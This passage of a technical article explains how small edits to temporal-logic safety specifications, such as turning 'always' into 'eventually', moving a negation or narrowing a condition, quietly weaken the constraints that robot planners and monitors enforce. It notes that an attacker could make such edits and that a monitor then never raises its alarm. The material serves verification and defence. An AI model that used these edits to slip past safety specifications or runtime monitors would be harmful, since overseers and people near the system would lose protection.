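# Small edits that weaken temporal-logic safety specifications without breaking their syntax

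## From a written requirement to a formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "the pump never runs dry" or "the door stays shut until the train has stopped". Amir Pnueli brought it to the study of programs in 1977, and engineers now use it to write requirements for circuits, software and robots. Each formula has an exact meaning, so a machine can test a recorded behaviour against it or search for a behaviour that meets it. The formula or set of formulas that the machine enforces is the system's specification.

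A machine enforces the formula it receives, even if that formula differs from what the requirement's writer intended. Changing one operator, number or negation can leave a formula that is still grammatical but no longer rules out the behaviour the requirement was meant to prevent. The damage depends on what the formula means and on what happens to it after a person, or increasingly a language model, writes it.

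### The path from text to machine

The operator of a delivery robot that works around people might give it three instructions: deliver the parcel; never enter the exclusion zone; and whenever a human is near, be stopped at the next step.

The first job is to find the propositions, the basic statements that are true or false at any one moment. This text contains four of them: d (delivered), z (in the exclusion zone), h (human near) and s (stopped). Other software decides from the map and the sensors whether each one holds. A language model then combines them into a formula:

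F d ∧ G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s)

F means "eventually", G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The parts joined by ∧ are clauses, and here each clause represents one of the operator's instructions.

A parser turns the string into a tree of operators, or rejects it if the brackets and operators do not fit the grammar. Depending on the use, the formula then goes to a planner, a monitor or a verifier. A planner searches for a course of action that satisfies the formula. A monitor tracks the running robot and raises an alarm when it violates the formula. A verifier takes a model of the robot and its controller and tries to prove that every behaviour the model can produce satisfies the formula. All three use the formula, not the operator's written requirement. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe much the same path for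 agents built on language models in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They place the bottleneck at the first step, obtaining a formula that means the same as the requirement.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a language model to translate sentences into formulas. The tool gives the model a short explanation of the operators and two worked examples, then prompts it to match fragments of the sentence with fragments of the formula before writing the whole formula. For two grants g0 and g1, for instance, "do not hold at the same time" becomes ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The tool queries the model several times and displays the version with the most votes. The user can edit, add or delete the matched fragments and run the model again, which is easier than rewriting a whole formula. A standard parser reads the result.

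To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a machine to find hard. The tool's first attempt matched the expert's meaning in 16 cases (44.4%), and human corrections to the fragments raised that to 31 (86.1%). The models behind those figures are now outdated. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from software documents to six models of the 2025 generation, five times each, and checked the 450 formulas by hand. Without human help, the weakest model got 63% of its formulas right and the strongest 83%, so roughly a quarter of all the formulas were wrong.

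The error counts matter more here than the ranking. Incorrect syntax appeared only twice, while part of the requirement was missing 32 times, and 23 times the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement. Another 29 entries concern badly formulated propositions. One formula can be counted under several headings. The models in this test chose their own propositions and often combined several conditions into one, so a formula could have the right structure and still fail because of what its letters stood for. In the robot's case, G ¬z is only as reliable as the software that decides when z is true.

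Translations into other formal languages can also be grammatical but have the wrong meaning. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. This range is a poor guide to how often a temporal-logic translator fails, because it comes from one benchmark in a related language and they give seven of the survey's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

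### Traces and the operators of LTL

The formula above is in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states, numbered from 0, that records one possible behaviour of the system. Each state fixes which propositions hold at that moment. Real runs end, so *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes them infinite by repeating the final state. The robot example uses the same convention, so the robot stays in its last state for ever after its last move.

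The truth conditions fit in a small table, in which φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | True at position i when |
|---|---|
| p (a proposition) | p holds in state i |
| ¬φ | φ is false at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at i |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of φ and ψ is true at i |
| φ → ψ | φ is false at i, or ψ is true at i |
| X φ | φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some k ≥ i, and φ is true at every j with i ≤ j < k |
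| F φ | φ is true at some k ≥ i |
| G φ | φ is true at every k ≥ i |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

Some of these conditions differ from everyday English. "Eventually" includes the present, so F φ is true if φ holds now. An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. "Until" requires its second condition to occur, so φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds, however long φ lasts. Nesting also changes the moment from which an operator is evaluated. In G(h → X s), X counts from each moment when h holds, so the robot must be stopped one step after every moment when a human is near.

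Since a plan is a finite list of actions, a planner may instead use a variant of LTL for finite traces, as Dantas and colleagues do in their definition of a safe plan. The two versions can give different results at the end of a run. In the usual finite version, the last state has no successor, so X s is false there, and G(h → X s) fails if a human walks up to the parked robot in that state. If the last state is repeated forever, the parked robot is still stopped at the next step and the clause is true.

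### Why the robot takes the detour

The robot has two routes to its destination. The short one takes 6 steps and crosses the exclusion zone, which the robot occupies in states 3 and 4. The detour takes 10 steps and avoids the zone. No one comes near the robot on either route. The planner prefers the plan with the fewest steps.

On the short route, d holds in state 6 and every later state, so F d is true. Since h never holds, h → X s is true in every state, and the clause containing it is also true. But z holds in state 3, so G ¬z is false, which makes the whole conjunction false. On the detour, d holds from state 10 onwards and neither z nor h ever holds, so all three clauses are true. Standing still at the start would satisfy the second and third clauses but fail the first, because d would never hold. The planner must therefore return the detour.

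G ¬z is the only clause that excludes the short route, and it makes the robot's route four steps longer. A planner that minimises steps and is working correctly will return the short route as soon as the formula allows it.

The third clause takes effect when a human is near. If a human is near only in state 4 of the detour, s must hold in state 5, so the robot pauses for one step and delivers in state 11. If the human stays near from state 4 onwards, the robot must stand still from state 5 onwards, and no plan along the detour can satisfy both the third clause and F d.

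### Adding distances, speeds and deadlines

The proposition "human near" and the phrase "at the next step" leave the distance and the duration unspecified. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which makes both explicit. According to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), STL extends LTL by applying formulas to continuous signals rather than discrete sequences and by allowing explicit time constraints. A trace in STL is a signal, which assigns a value to each moment, and a predicate compares that value with a threshold.

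The STL specification covers how the robot behaves around people during a 60-second run. It uses two signals: dist, the distance in metres to the nearest person, and speed, in metres per second.

G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) ∧ G[0,60](dist < 1.5 → F[0,2](speed ≤ 0.1))

The first clause requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from everyone. The second requires that, whenever somebody is closer than 1.5 metres, the robot slow to 0.1 metres per second or less at some moment within the next two seconds.

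*Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) gives truth conditions that resemble those of LTL but add a time window to the temporal operators. At time t, the predicate x ≥ c is true when the value of x is at least c. F[a,b] φ is true at t when φ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ is true when φ is true at every moment in that window. φ U[a,b] ψ is true when ψ is true at some moment in the window and φ is true up to then.

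Tools differ on whether "up to then" includes the moment when ψ becomes true. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, does not require φ to hold at that moment, but *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does. The same formula can therefore mean different things in two tools before anyone has edited it. The robot's formula avoids this problem because it contains no U.

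When operators are nested, their time windows add up. The second clause also applies at second 60, and from there F[0,2] extends to second 62. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses the term "temporal horizon" for the most future time that evaluating a formula can require. The robot's formula has a horizon of 62 seconds, but the run lasts only 60.

Suppose a person steps within 1.5 metres of the robot half a second before the recording ends, and the robot is still moving at the end. Maler and Ničković cut every window off at the end of the signal, so under their convention the robot has broken the rule. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues leave the verdict open, because their monitor reports a violation only if no possible continuation of the recording would satisfy the formula.

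Their monitor works with a number rather than a bare true or false. This number, the robustness of a trace with respect to a formula, measures by how much the trace satisfies the formula (if positive) or violates it (if negative). The rules follow the structure of the formula:

- x ≥ c has robustness x − c, and x ≤ c has robustness c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger.
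- G takes the least value in its window, F the greatest.

Take a moment at which a person stands 1.2 metres away, and let the robot's lowest speed in the following two seconds be 0.04 metres per second. An "if" amounts to "the condition is false or the consequence is true", so its robustness is the larger of two numbers. The first is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, because the condition does hold. The second is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, because the robot slows down enough. The result is 0.06. If this is the worst moment of the run for the second clause, and nobody ever comes closer than 0.8 metres, the first clause has robustness 0.3 and the whole formula has the smaller value, 0.06. (That comparison sets metres against metres per second, which is a good reason to read the number with care when a formula mixes signals.)

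A robustness of exactly 0 does not determine whether a formula is true. When a person is exactly 0.5 metres away, dist ≥ 0.5 is true and dist > 0.5 is false, but both have robustness 0. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* uses the true-or-false conditions to decide such cases, while Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfied.

A planner can maximise robustness, and a monitor can use it to warn before a rule is broken. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a monitor that computes robustness while a robot runs. No monitor can read future values, so the tool rewrites a formula with time-limited future operators as one about the past. For the robot, the final verdict on a given moment may therefore come two seconds later. Robustness measures distance from the thresholds in the formula, so it cannot help decide whether those thresholds are right.

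### Safety and liveness

Requirements differ in when a violation can be detected. Alpern and Schneider made this difference precise by treating a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it.

A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. G ¬z is a safety property. The short route violates it in state 3, and nothing the robot does afterward can undo the violation. G(h → X s) is also a safety property, but violating it takes two consecutive states, one in which a human is near and the next in which the robot is not stopped.

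P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts it in P, and F d is the standard example. The definition counts every logically possible continuation, even those no real robot could bring about, so a robot with a flat battery in a locked cupboard has not yet violated F d. A monitor can therefore report a breach of G ¬z in the state where it occurs, but it can never report a breach of F d from what it has recorded so far.

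The robot's full LTL specification combines two safety clauses with a liveness clause, and is itself neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the safety part of φ U ψ forbids φ from ceasing to hold before ψ holds, and the liveness part requires ψ to hold eventually. The only property in both classes is the one that contains every trace and therefore forbids nothing.

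The deadline in F[0,2](speed ≤ 0.1) makes failure final once the speed has stayed above 0.1 for the first two seconds, even though the "eventually" makes the formula look like a liveness property. For a signal that arrives as a series of samples, the whole STL specification is a safety property, and any violation can be detected by second 62.

### When one formula is weaker than another

If a formula corresponds to the set of traces that satisfy it, we can compare two formulas by comparing their sets. Formula B is weaker than formula A, and A is stronger than B, when every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B but some traces satisfy only B. The formulas are equivalent if their sets are the same, even if they are written differently. They are incomparable if each allows some trace that the other forbids.

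This matters for enforcement because Alpern and Schneider define a program as having a property when every trace it can produce belongs to that property. A system that satisfies A therefore satisfies any weaker B, but a proof that it satisfies B does not rule out the extra traces that B allows. The harm from weakening depends on whether those traces include dangerous ones and, in planning, on whether a dangerous one ranks above the alternatives under the planner's objective, as the short route does for the robot.

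A plain sentence can already contain both a stronger and a weaker formula. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The warning about A may belong to the whole task or only to the trip to C:

F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

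Any trace that satisfies the upper formula avoids the forbidden area A throughout and reaches B or C. It therefore satisfies the left half of the lower formula if it reaches B and the right half if it reaches C. The lower formula is weaker because it also accepts traces that pass through A on the way to B, and these are the only traces it adds.

Honest errors can also produce a formula that is stronger than the intended one or incomparable with it. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", nl2spec at first produced G(a ∧ b) instead of G(a → b). The wrong formula is stronger because it requires a to hold all the time. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), but the tool produced G(a → X X b). Suppose a holds only in state 0. If b also holds only in state 0, the trace satisfies only the expert's formula; if b holds only in state 2, it satisfies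 only the tool's. Neither formula implies the other, so a check for weakening alone would miss the difference.

Comparing two formulas as strings is not enough to tell whether they mean the same thing. GPT 5.2, which had the best single-attempt score in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, produced structurally identical formulas in only 37% of the pairs of runs on the same requirement. In several cases, the formulas differed because the model had expressed the same meaning in different ways. The size of an edit does not show its effect either, since the same change can weaken a formula when made in one place and strengthen it when made in another.

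The planner receives the same string regardless of who or what made the change. An attacker may alter the text or the formula at some point before planning. A translator may make an honest mistake. One requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test permitted manual override except under two named conditions, and the models tended to write formulas that require the override to be available when neither condition holds and impose nothing when one does. An automatic repair program may also weaken a formula by editing it until it parses or until a planner can find a solution. For example, if a human stands beside the robot forever, no plan along the detour satisfies the whole LTL specification, and deleting G(h → X s) is a quick way to make one possible.

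## How to tell whether an edit weakens a formula

An edit changes one part of a formula, such as an operator, a proposition or a clause, and leaves the rest as it was. Two facts usually settle whether the whole formula becomes weaker: whether the new part is weaker than the old one, and how many negations stand above it. An even number of negations, including none, puts the part in a positive position, and an odd number puts it in a negative position. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, define polarity this way and use it to predict how a formula responds to a change:

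- In a positive position, weakening the part weakens the whole formula, and strengthening the part strengthens it.
- In a negative position, weakening the part strengthens the whole formula, and strengthening the part weakens it.

This rule gives only the direction of any change. The old and new formulas can still be equivalent, for instance when another clause already forbids every trace the edit would have let in.

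### Counting negations

You can find the polarity of a part by counting the negations on the path from that part up to the root of the formula's tree. Each ¬ on the path counts as one, and so does each → that the path reaches from its condition, because φ → ψ means ¬φ ∨ ψ.

In the robot's clause G(h → X s), the path from s passes through X, the consequence of the "if", and G, so the count is 0 and s is positive. The path from h passes through the condition of the "if", so the count is 1 and h is negative. The larger parts X s and h → X s are both positive.

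If an edit narrows h to h ∧ d, the clause becomes G((h ∧ d) → X s). The new condition is stronger than h because it is true less often. But it is to the left of the implication, which is a negative position, so the clause becomes weaker, and the robot has to stop for people only once it has delivered the parcel. When a human is near in state 4 of the detour, the original clause forces the robot to pause, and it delivers in state 11. The edited clause lets it drive past the person and deliver in state 10, so a planner that minimises steps will choose that plan.

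Widening the condition to h ∨ z strengthens the clause, because the robot must then also stop one step after any moment in the exclusion zone. Widening the consequence from s to s ∨ d weakens it, since s is positive. Adding an "and" to the condition or an "or" to the consequence therefore weakens the clause.

Polarity also determines how much an edit to one part can weaken a formula. Since "true" is the weakest formula and "false" the strongest, the most permissive result comes from putting "true" in a positive position or "false" in a negative one. In the robot's clause, replacing h with "false" or s with "true" gives a formula that every trace satisfies.

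### Why the rule holds

Let φ[α] be a formula with one marked part α, and let φ[β] be the same formula with β in its place. Suppose α implies β at every position of every trace. For the proof, we work outwards from the marked part, one operator at a time, and check how each operator affects the direction of this implication.

With no operator above it, the marked part is the whole formula and the claim is just the assumption. Now suppose that φ[β] is true wherever φ[α] is, and add one more operator:

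- **And, or.** If φ[α] ∧ ψ is true at a position, then φ[α] and ψ are both true there, and so are φ[β] and ψ. The argument for "or" is the same.
- **Next, eventually, always.** These require φ at the next position, at some position from now on, or at every position from now on. Since φ[β] is true wherever φ[α] was, the requirement still holds.
- **Until.** If φ[α] U ψ is true because ψ holds at position k, then φ[β] holds at every position before k and the same k will do. If the marked part is on the right of U, the position at which it held also serves for the new part.
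- **Not.** If ¬φ[β] is true, then φ[β] is false, so φ[α] cannot be true either. Hence ¬φ[β] implies ¬φ[α], and the direction has reversed.

Each further negation reverses the direction again, so the direction depends only on whether the number of negations is odd or even. The proof also works for STL, because its time windows only limit the moments over which F, G and U range.

Li and Belardinelli (2022) prove a version of this result by the same induction in *A Sahlqvist-style Correspondence Theorem for Linear-time Temporal Logic*. They show that when every proposition in a formula becomes true in more places, a negation-free formula cannot become true in fewer places, and a negated formula cannot become true in more. Their version becomes the one above if a new proposition replaces the marked part.

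### Parts that occur more than once

The rule covers one occurrence at a time, but changing a proposition's definition alters all its occurrences, which may have different polarities. Gurfinkel and Chechik give an example that can be written in LTL as G(p → F(p ∧ q)), where p is negative in the condition and positive in the consequence.

For the robot, this becomes G(h → F(h ∧ s)), which means that whenever a human is near, the robot must be stopped while a human is near, either at that moment or later. The software that decides h might then widen its radius for "near" from one metre to two.

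If somebody passes once at 1.5 metres and the robot never stops, the trace satisfies the formula under the old radius and violates it under the new one. In a different run, somebody passes at half a metre while the robot is moving, and later somebody passes at 1.5 metres while it stands still. That trace violates the old version and satisfies the new one. The versions are incomparable, although the only change was to make one proposition weaker. (The connective "exactly when", ↔, causes the same trouble, because it contains each of its sides once in each polarity.)

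Counting negations can also miss an answer that exists. In G(p ∧ ¬p), p occurs in both polarities, but the formula is false of every trace, so redefining p has no effect. Gurfinkel and Chechik show why no fast test can catch all such cases. They use the formula (p → X p) ∨ φ, where φ is any formula that does not mention p. If φ is true of every trace, so is the whole formula, and changing p has no effect. If φ is false of some trace, the effect of weakening p has no fixed direction. A complete test would therefore have to decide whether an arbitrary formula is always true, which takes at least exponential time in the worst case for the branching-time logics they study. When counting negations gives no answer, a solver can compare the original and edited formulas directly by checking language inclusion.

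### Weaker, stronger or neither

The table applies the rule to common edits. Here, "weaker" and "stronger" both allow the two formulas to be equivalent. If an edit weakens a formula, the reverse edit strengthens it, and vice versa.

| Edit to the part | New part compared with old | Whole formula, positive position | Whole formula, negative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ becomes F φ | weaker | weaker | stronger |
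| X φ becomes F φ | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| φ U ψ becomes F ψ | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| φ ∧ ψ becomes φ ∨ ψ | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| φ ∧ ψ becomes φ | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| φ becomes φ ∧ ψ | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| φ → ψ becomes φ ∧ ψ | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| x ≥ c gets a lower c | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| the window of F grows | weaker | weaker | stronger |
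| the window of G grows | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| p becomes another proposition q | usually incomparable | usually incomparable | usually incomparable |
| φ becomes ¬φ | incomparable | usually incomparable | usually incomparable |

Flipping a negation usually changes a requirement rather than weakening it. Every trace satisfies exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so neither can be weaker than the other unless one of them is true of every trace. Deleting the negation from G ¬z leaves G z, which requires the robot to stay inside the exclusion zone for the whole run. No trace satisfies both formulas. The detour now violates the specification, and so does the short route, which is outside the zone in every state except 3 and 4.

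The old and new requirements can overlap when the flip is deeper in the formula. G(h → X ¬s) requires the robot to be moving one step after every moment when a human is near. A trace satisfies both this formula and the original exactly when no human ever comes near, so a test run on an empty floor would satisfy both.

Flipping a negation sometimes weakens a formula. For example, F c ∧ F ¬c requires a robot to be on its charger at some moment and off it at another. Dropping the negation leaves only F c, so the robot no longer has to leave the charger. Moving a negation, which is a different edit, can also weaken a formula. G ¬z requires the robot to stay outside the zone at all times, but ¬G z is equivalent to F ¬z, which requires only one moment outside it.

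### Small edits and large gaps

Changing G ¬z to F ¬z greatly weakens the formula, as counting the short traces that satisfy each version shows. A ten-step trace of the single proposition z is a string of ten true-or-false values, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible traces. G ¬z holds only on the trace in which z is always false. F ¬z holds on 1,023 traces, all except the one in which z is always true.

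*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) turns such counts into a general measure. It defines the size of a formula as the fraction of traces, up to a chosen length, that satisfy it, and the distance between two formulas as the fraction that satisfy exactly one of them. The paper's program computes these fractions by giving each proposition a separate variable for each time step and passing the resulting expression to a model counter, which counts the assignments that make it true.

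Two tools that repair faulty specifications use related scores. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) presents AuRUS, which averages the share of the old formula's traces that the new one keeps and the share of the new formula's traces that the old one allowed. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name, which divides the number of traces that satisfy both formulas by the number that satisfy at least one. ACoRe also scores textual closeness by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other.

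Here are all four measures for changes to G ¬z, computed from exact ten-step counts.

| New formula | Character edits | Traces allowed | Distance (Íncer Romeo and colleagues) | Similarity (AuRUS) | Similarity (ACoRe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬F z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬z | 1 | 512 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.002 |
| F ¬z | 1 | 1,023 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| G z | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting G ¬z as ¬F z preserves its meaning but takes more character edits than any of the damaging changes. The number of character edits is therefore no guide to how much the meaning has changed.

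The semantic scores also have limits. The distance between G ¬z and G z is tiny because both formulas reject almost every trace, even though no trace satisfies both. On infinite traces the distance is exactly 0, since each formula holds on only one trace out of infinitely many. AuRUS's score cannot fall below 0.5 for a weakening, because a weaker formula still accepts every trace the original accepted. Even replacing G ¬z with "true" would score 0.500. All three scores are symmetric, so an edit that weakens a formula gets the same score as the reverse edit, which strengthens it.

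A more basic problem for safety is that these counts weigh every trace equally, while a planner picks the trace that suits its objective. Suppose an edited formula accepted one more ten-step trace than G ¬z does, the one in which z holds only in states 3 and 4. The distance would be 1 in 1,024, but the extra trace would be the short route through the exclusion zone. Íncer Romeo and colleagues describe a version that gives traces different weights, but leave the choice of weights to later work.

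### Counting when the formulas are larger

Exact counting becomes slow for large formulas. Íncer Romeo and colleagues report that for safety formulas one known algorithm takes time linear in the length of the traces but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), who classified the complexity of counting for all of LTL in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, do not think this is a major concern in practice because specifications are usually short. But Brizzio and colleagues found that an exact method that translates the formula into a propositional one quickly became infeasible on the 26 specifications they wanted to repair.

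AuRUS therefore approximates. The tool builds an automaton, a graph whose paths correspond to the traces the formula allows, and counts the paths of a given length that end in an accepting state. Their worked example has the same structure as the robot's clause G(h → X s), so its letters can be h and s here. The automaton has one state in which the robot owes nothing and another in which it must be stopped now. From the first, two of the four combinations of h and s lead back to it (those without a human) and two lead to the other state. From the other state s must hold, which leaves one combination in each direction. The transfer matrix records these numbers:

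T = [2 2; 1 1], T⁴ = [54 54; 27 27]

The run starts in the state with no pending obligations, so the first row gives 54 + 54 = 108 paths of length 4. The exact method counts 351 lassos, which are finite paths ending in a loop that repeats forever. This count is higher because one path can extend to several lassos. For other formulas, the approximate count can be too high if an accepting state is not on any loop.

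The repair search depends on ranking formulas in the right order, which the approximation mostly does. Brizzio and colleagues ranked ten sets of 50 random formulas by their counts. At length 10, the approximation reproduced the exact ranking in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the tenth. It took 2 seconds per set, compared with about 6,000 for exact counting.

Counting the paths that satisfy each formula separately can still miss a replaced requirement. By the same calculation, the flipped clause G(h → X ¬s) also has 108 paths, but only 16 paths satisfy both clauses, all without a human. The repair tools therefore count the paths that the formulas share as well as the paths that satisfy each one.

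### The same edits in repair tools

Every edit discussed so far also has a legitimate use. AuRUS repairs specifications that no controller can guarantee to satisfy whatever its environment does. It mutates formulas at random, keeps the candidates that score best and mutates those again. Its mutations swap "always", "eventually", "next" and "not" for one another, swap "and", "or" and "until" for one another, and replace propositions with other propositions or with constants. Brizzio and colleagues, who developed AuRUS, warn that negating a formula looks like a single change but can completely reverse the behaviour it describes.

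One of their examples is an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes. Under one guarantee, neither process gets a grant while the resource is unavailable: G(¬a → (¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂)), where a means "available". AuRUS can reach a workable specification in two mutations. The first replaces a with "false". Because a is negated in the antecedent of the implication, its position is positive, and the change strengthens the guarantee to G(¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂), which forbids all grants. The second changes "and" to "or", also in a positive position, and weakens the result to G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), which forbids only simultaneous grants. The final guarantee is incomparable with the original because it adds mutual exclusion but drops the ban on granting an unavailable resource.

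ACoRe resolves conflicts between requirements that cannot all hold in some situation. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate its mutation operator with five changes to F(p → G r). The comparisons in the last column follow from the formulas' meanings.

| Published mutation | Change | Compared with F(p → G r) |
|---|---|---|
| G(p → G r) | eventually becomes always | stronger |
| F(p ∧ G r) | "if" becomes "and" | stronger |
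| F(p → ¬r) | always becomes "not" | incomparable |
| F(true → G r), that is, F G r | p becomes "true" | stronger |
| F(p → G q) | r becomes q | incomparable |

None of the five edits weakens the formula. But if it were negated, the three edits that strengthened it would weaken the negated formula.

*Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Caldas, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes such edits to diagnose failures. The tool starts with a requirement that a recorded run has violated and alters its time bounds, thresholds and connectives until the run satisfies some of the altered versions. In one example, a car must increase its sideways gap from a nearby vehicle within a second if that gap is less than 3.5 metres. Lowering the threshold to 2.8006 metres makes the requirement apply in fewer situations and removes the violation, which helps engineers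 see where to look for its cause. Any edit that makes a failed run pass must admit at least one new trace, so it either weakens the requirement or replaces it with an incomparable one. Caldas and colleagues use the altered formulas for diagnosis and do not recommend adopting them.

Carvalho and colleagues do propose adopting some of theirs, and their main example is a pump that drains a mine. In their formulas m means that methane is present, p that the pump is on, and h that the water is high (no longer "human near"). They write □ and ○ for G and X, and the two goals are:

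□(m → ○¬p)

□(h → ○p)

The pump must be off one step after methane appears, since running it could cause an explosion, and on one step after the water is high, since the mine could flood. If methane and high water occur together, no controller can meet both goals. Requirements engineers had earlier proposed two ways out by hand, and ACoRe finds both. One keeps the methane goal and limits the water goal to □((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p). The other keeps the water goal and limits the methane goal:

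□((m ∧ ¬h) → ○¬p)

Because m is in a negative position and m ∧ ¬h is stronger than m, replacing m with m ∧ ¬h weakens the methane goal. For example, the original methane goal forbids a trace with methane and high water in state 0 and the pump running in state 1. The edited goal allows this trace, and the unchanged water goal requires the pump to be on.

Counting traces cannot help choose between the two repairs, because they have the same form and add the same number of traces, even though one allows a risk of flooding and the other a risk of explosion. The three propositions give 4,096 possible traces of four steps. By AuRUS's method, the methane goal allows 1,728 of them before the edit and 2,744 after, and the counts for the water goal are the same.

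ACoRe's search doesn't score how dangerous a candidate formula is either. In one of its algorithms, 70% of the score depends on how many conflicts a candidate removes, and the rest is split equally among consistency, textual similarity and semantic similarity. Carvalho and colleagues leave the final choice to an engineer. The engineer may choose a formula that lets the pump run in methane, with good reason to think flooding is the greater threat in a particular mine, but an attacker could submit the same formula to cause harm.

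## Replacing "always" with "eventually" and moving operators

Changing one letter of the robot's clause G ¬z gives F ¬z, which asks for only a single moment outside the exclusion zone. The specification is now:

F d ∧ F ¬z ∧ G(h → X s)

F ¬z is true in state 0 whenever the robot starts outside the zone, as it does here, so the clause excludes no route on any map. The short route already satisfied the other two clauses, so the planner now selects it over the detour and sends the robot through the zone. Moving the negation to get ¬G z has the same effect.

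### What a monitor can still report

A monitor given the edited formula cannot detect the mistake either. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that reads a run state by state and returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. A verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent. On the short route, the original clause gives "?" in states 0 to 2 and "false" in state 3, when the robot enters the zone. The edited clause gives "true" in state 0, and the verdict stays "true" while the robot drives through the zone.

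The edit has turned a safety property into a liveness property, because the robot could always still leave the zone later.

Bollig calls a formula monitorable if, after any finite observation, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. F ¬z is still monitorable, because one moment outside the zone makes it true. But "true" is the only definite verdict it can produce, so an alarm triggered by "false" will never sound.

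The monitor can still raise alarms about the other clauses, because a conjunction becomes false as soon as one of its clauses does. For example, it still reports a robot that fails to stop for a person. An engineer who tests the monitor by stepping in front of the robot would see it work, and might wrongly conclude that it also detects zone violations.

### Two formulas between "always" and "eventually"

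Inserting an F next to the G, rather than replacing the G, gives FG ¬z or GF ¬z. Together with the original and F ¬z they form a chain, written here for any proposition p:

G p ⇒ FG p ⇒ GF p ⇒ F p

If p always holds, it holds from state 0 onwards, so FG p is true. If p holds from some state onwards, then every state has a later one in which p holds, so GF p is true. If p keeps recurring, it holds at least once, so F p is true. None of these implications works in reverse, as the traces in the table show for p = ¬z.

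| Formula | Where the robot must be | Trace it accepts but the formula above it rejects | Definite verdict a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬z | always outside the zone | | "false" |
| FG ¬z | outside from some moment on | inside in states 3 and 4 only | none |
| GF ¬z | outside again and again, forever | inside in every second state, forever | none |
| F ¬z | outside at least once | outside in state 0, inside forever after | "true" |

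All three weaker formulas accept the short route, so any of them would change the planner's choice. GF ¬z may be the hardest to spot, because the clause still begins with "always". A monitor's verdict on it also stays at "?", because after any finite run the robot could stay outside forever, which satisfies the formula, or stay inside forever, which violates it. The verdict on FG ¬z stays at "?" for the same reason.

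*Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) makes legitimate use of this chain, building from it a logic with five truth values so that engineers can see how badly a system breaks a rule. The value of "always p" is a four-digit string recording which of the four formulas in the chain are true. The short route scores 0111 for "always outside the zone", the mildest kind of violation. The scale distinguishes only between no violations, finitely many and infinitely many, so two steps inside the zone score the same as two million. But only 1111 counts as true, and 0111 is still a degree of false. Replacing G ¬z with FG ¬z in ordinary LTL removes that distinction, so the planner treats the short route as fully correct.

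On finite traces, GF ¬z and FG ¬z mean the same thing. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) defines F φ as true when φ holds at some position from now to the end of the trace, and G φ as true when φ holds at all of them. GF ¬z therefore requires F ¬z to hold even in the last state, so the robot must be outside the zone then. This is also sufficient, because the last state lies ahead of all the others. FG ¬z requires the robot to stay outside the zone from some state until the end, and being outside in the last state is enough to satisfy it. Both formulas therefore require only that the robot finish outside the zone, and a planner that uses finite traces can take it through the zone any number of times before then.

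### Splitting "until"

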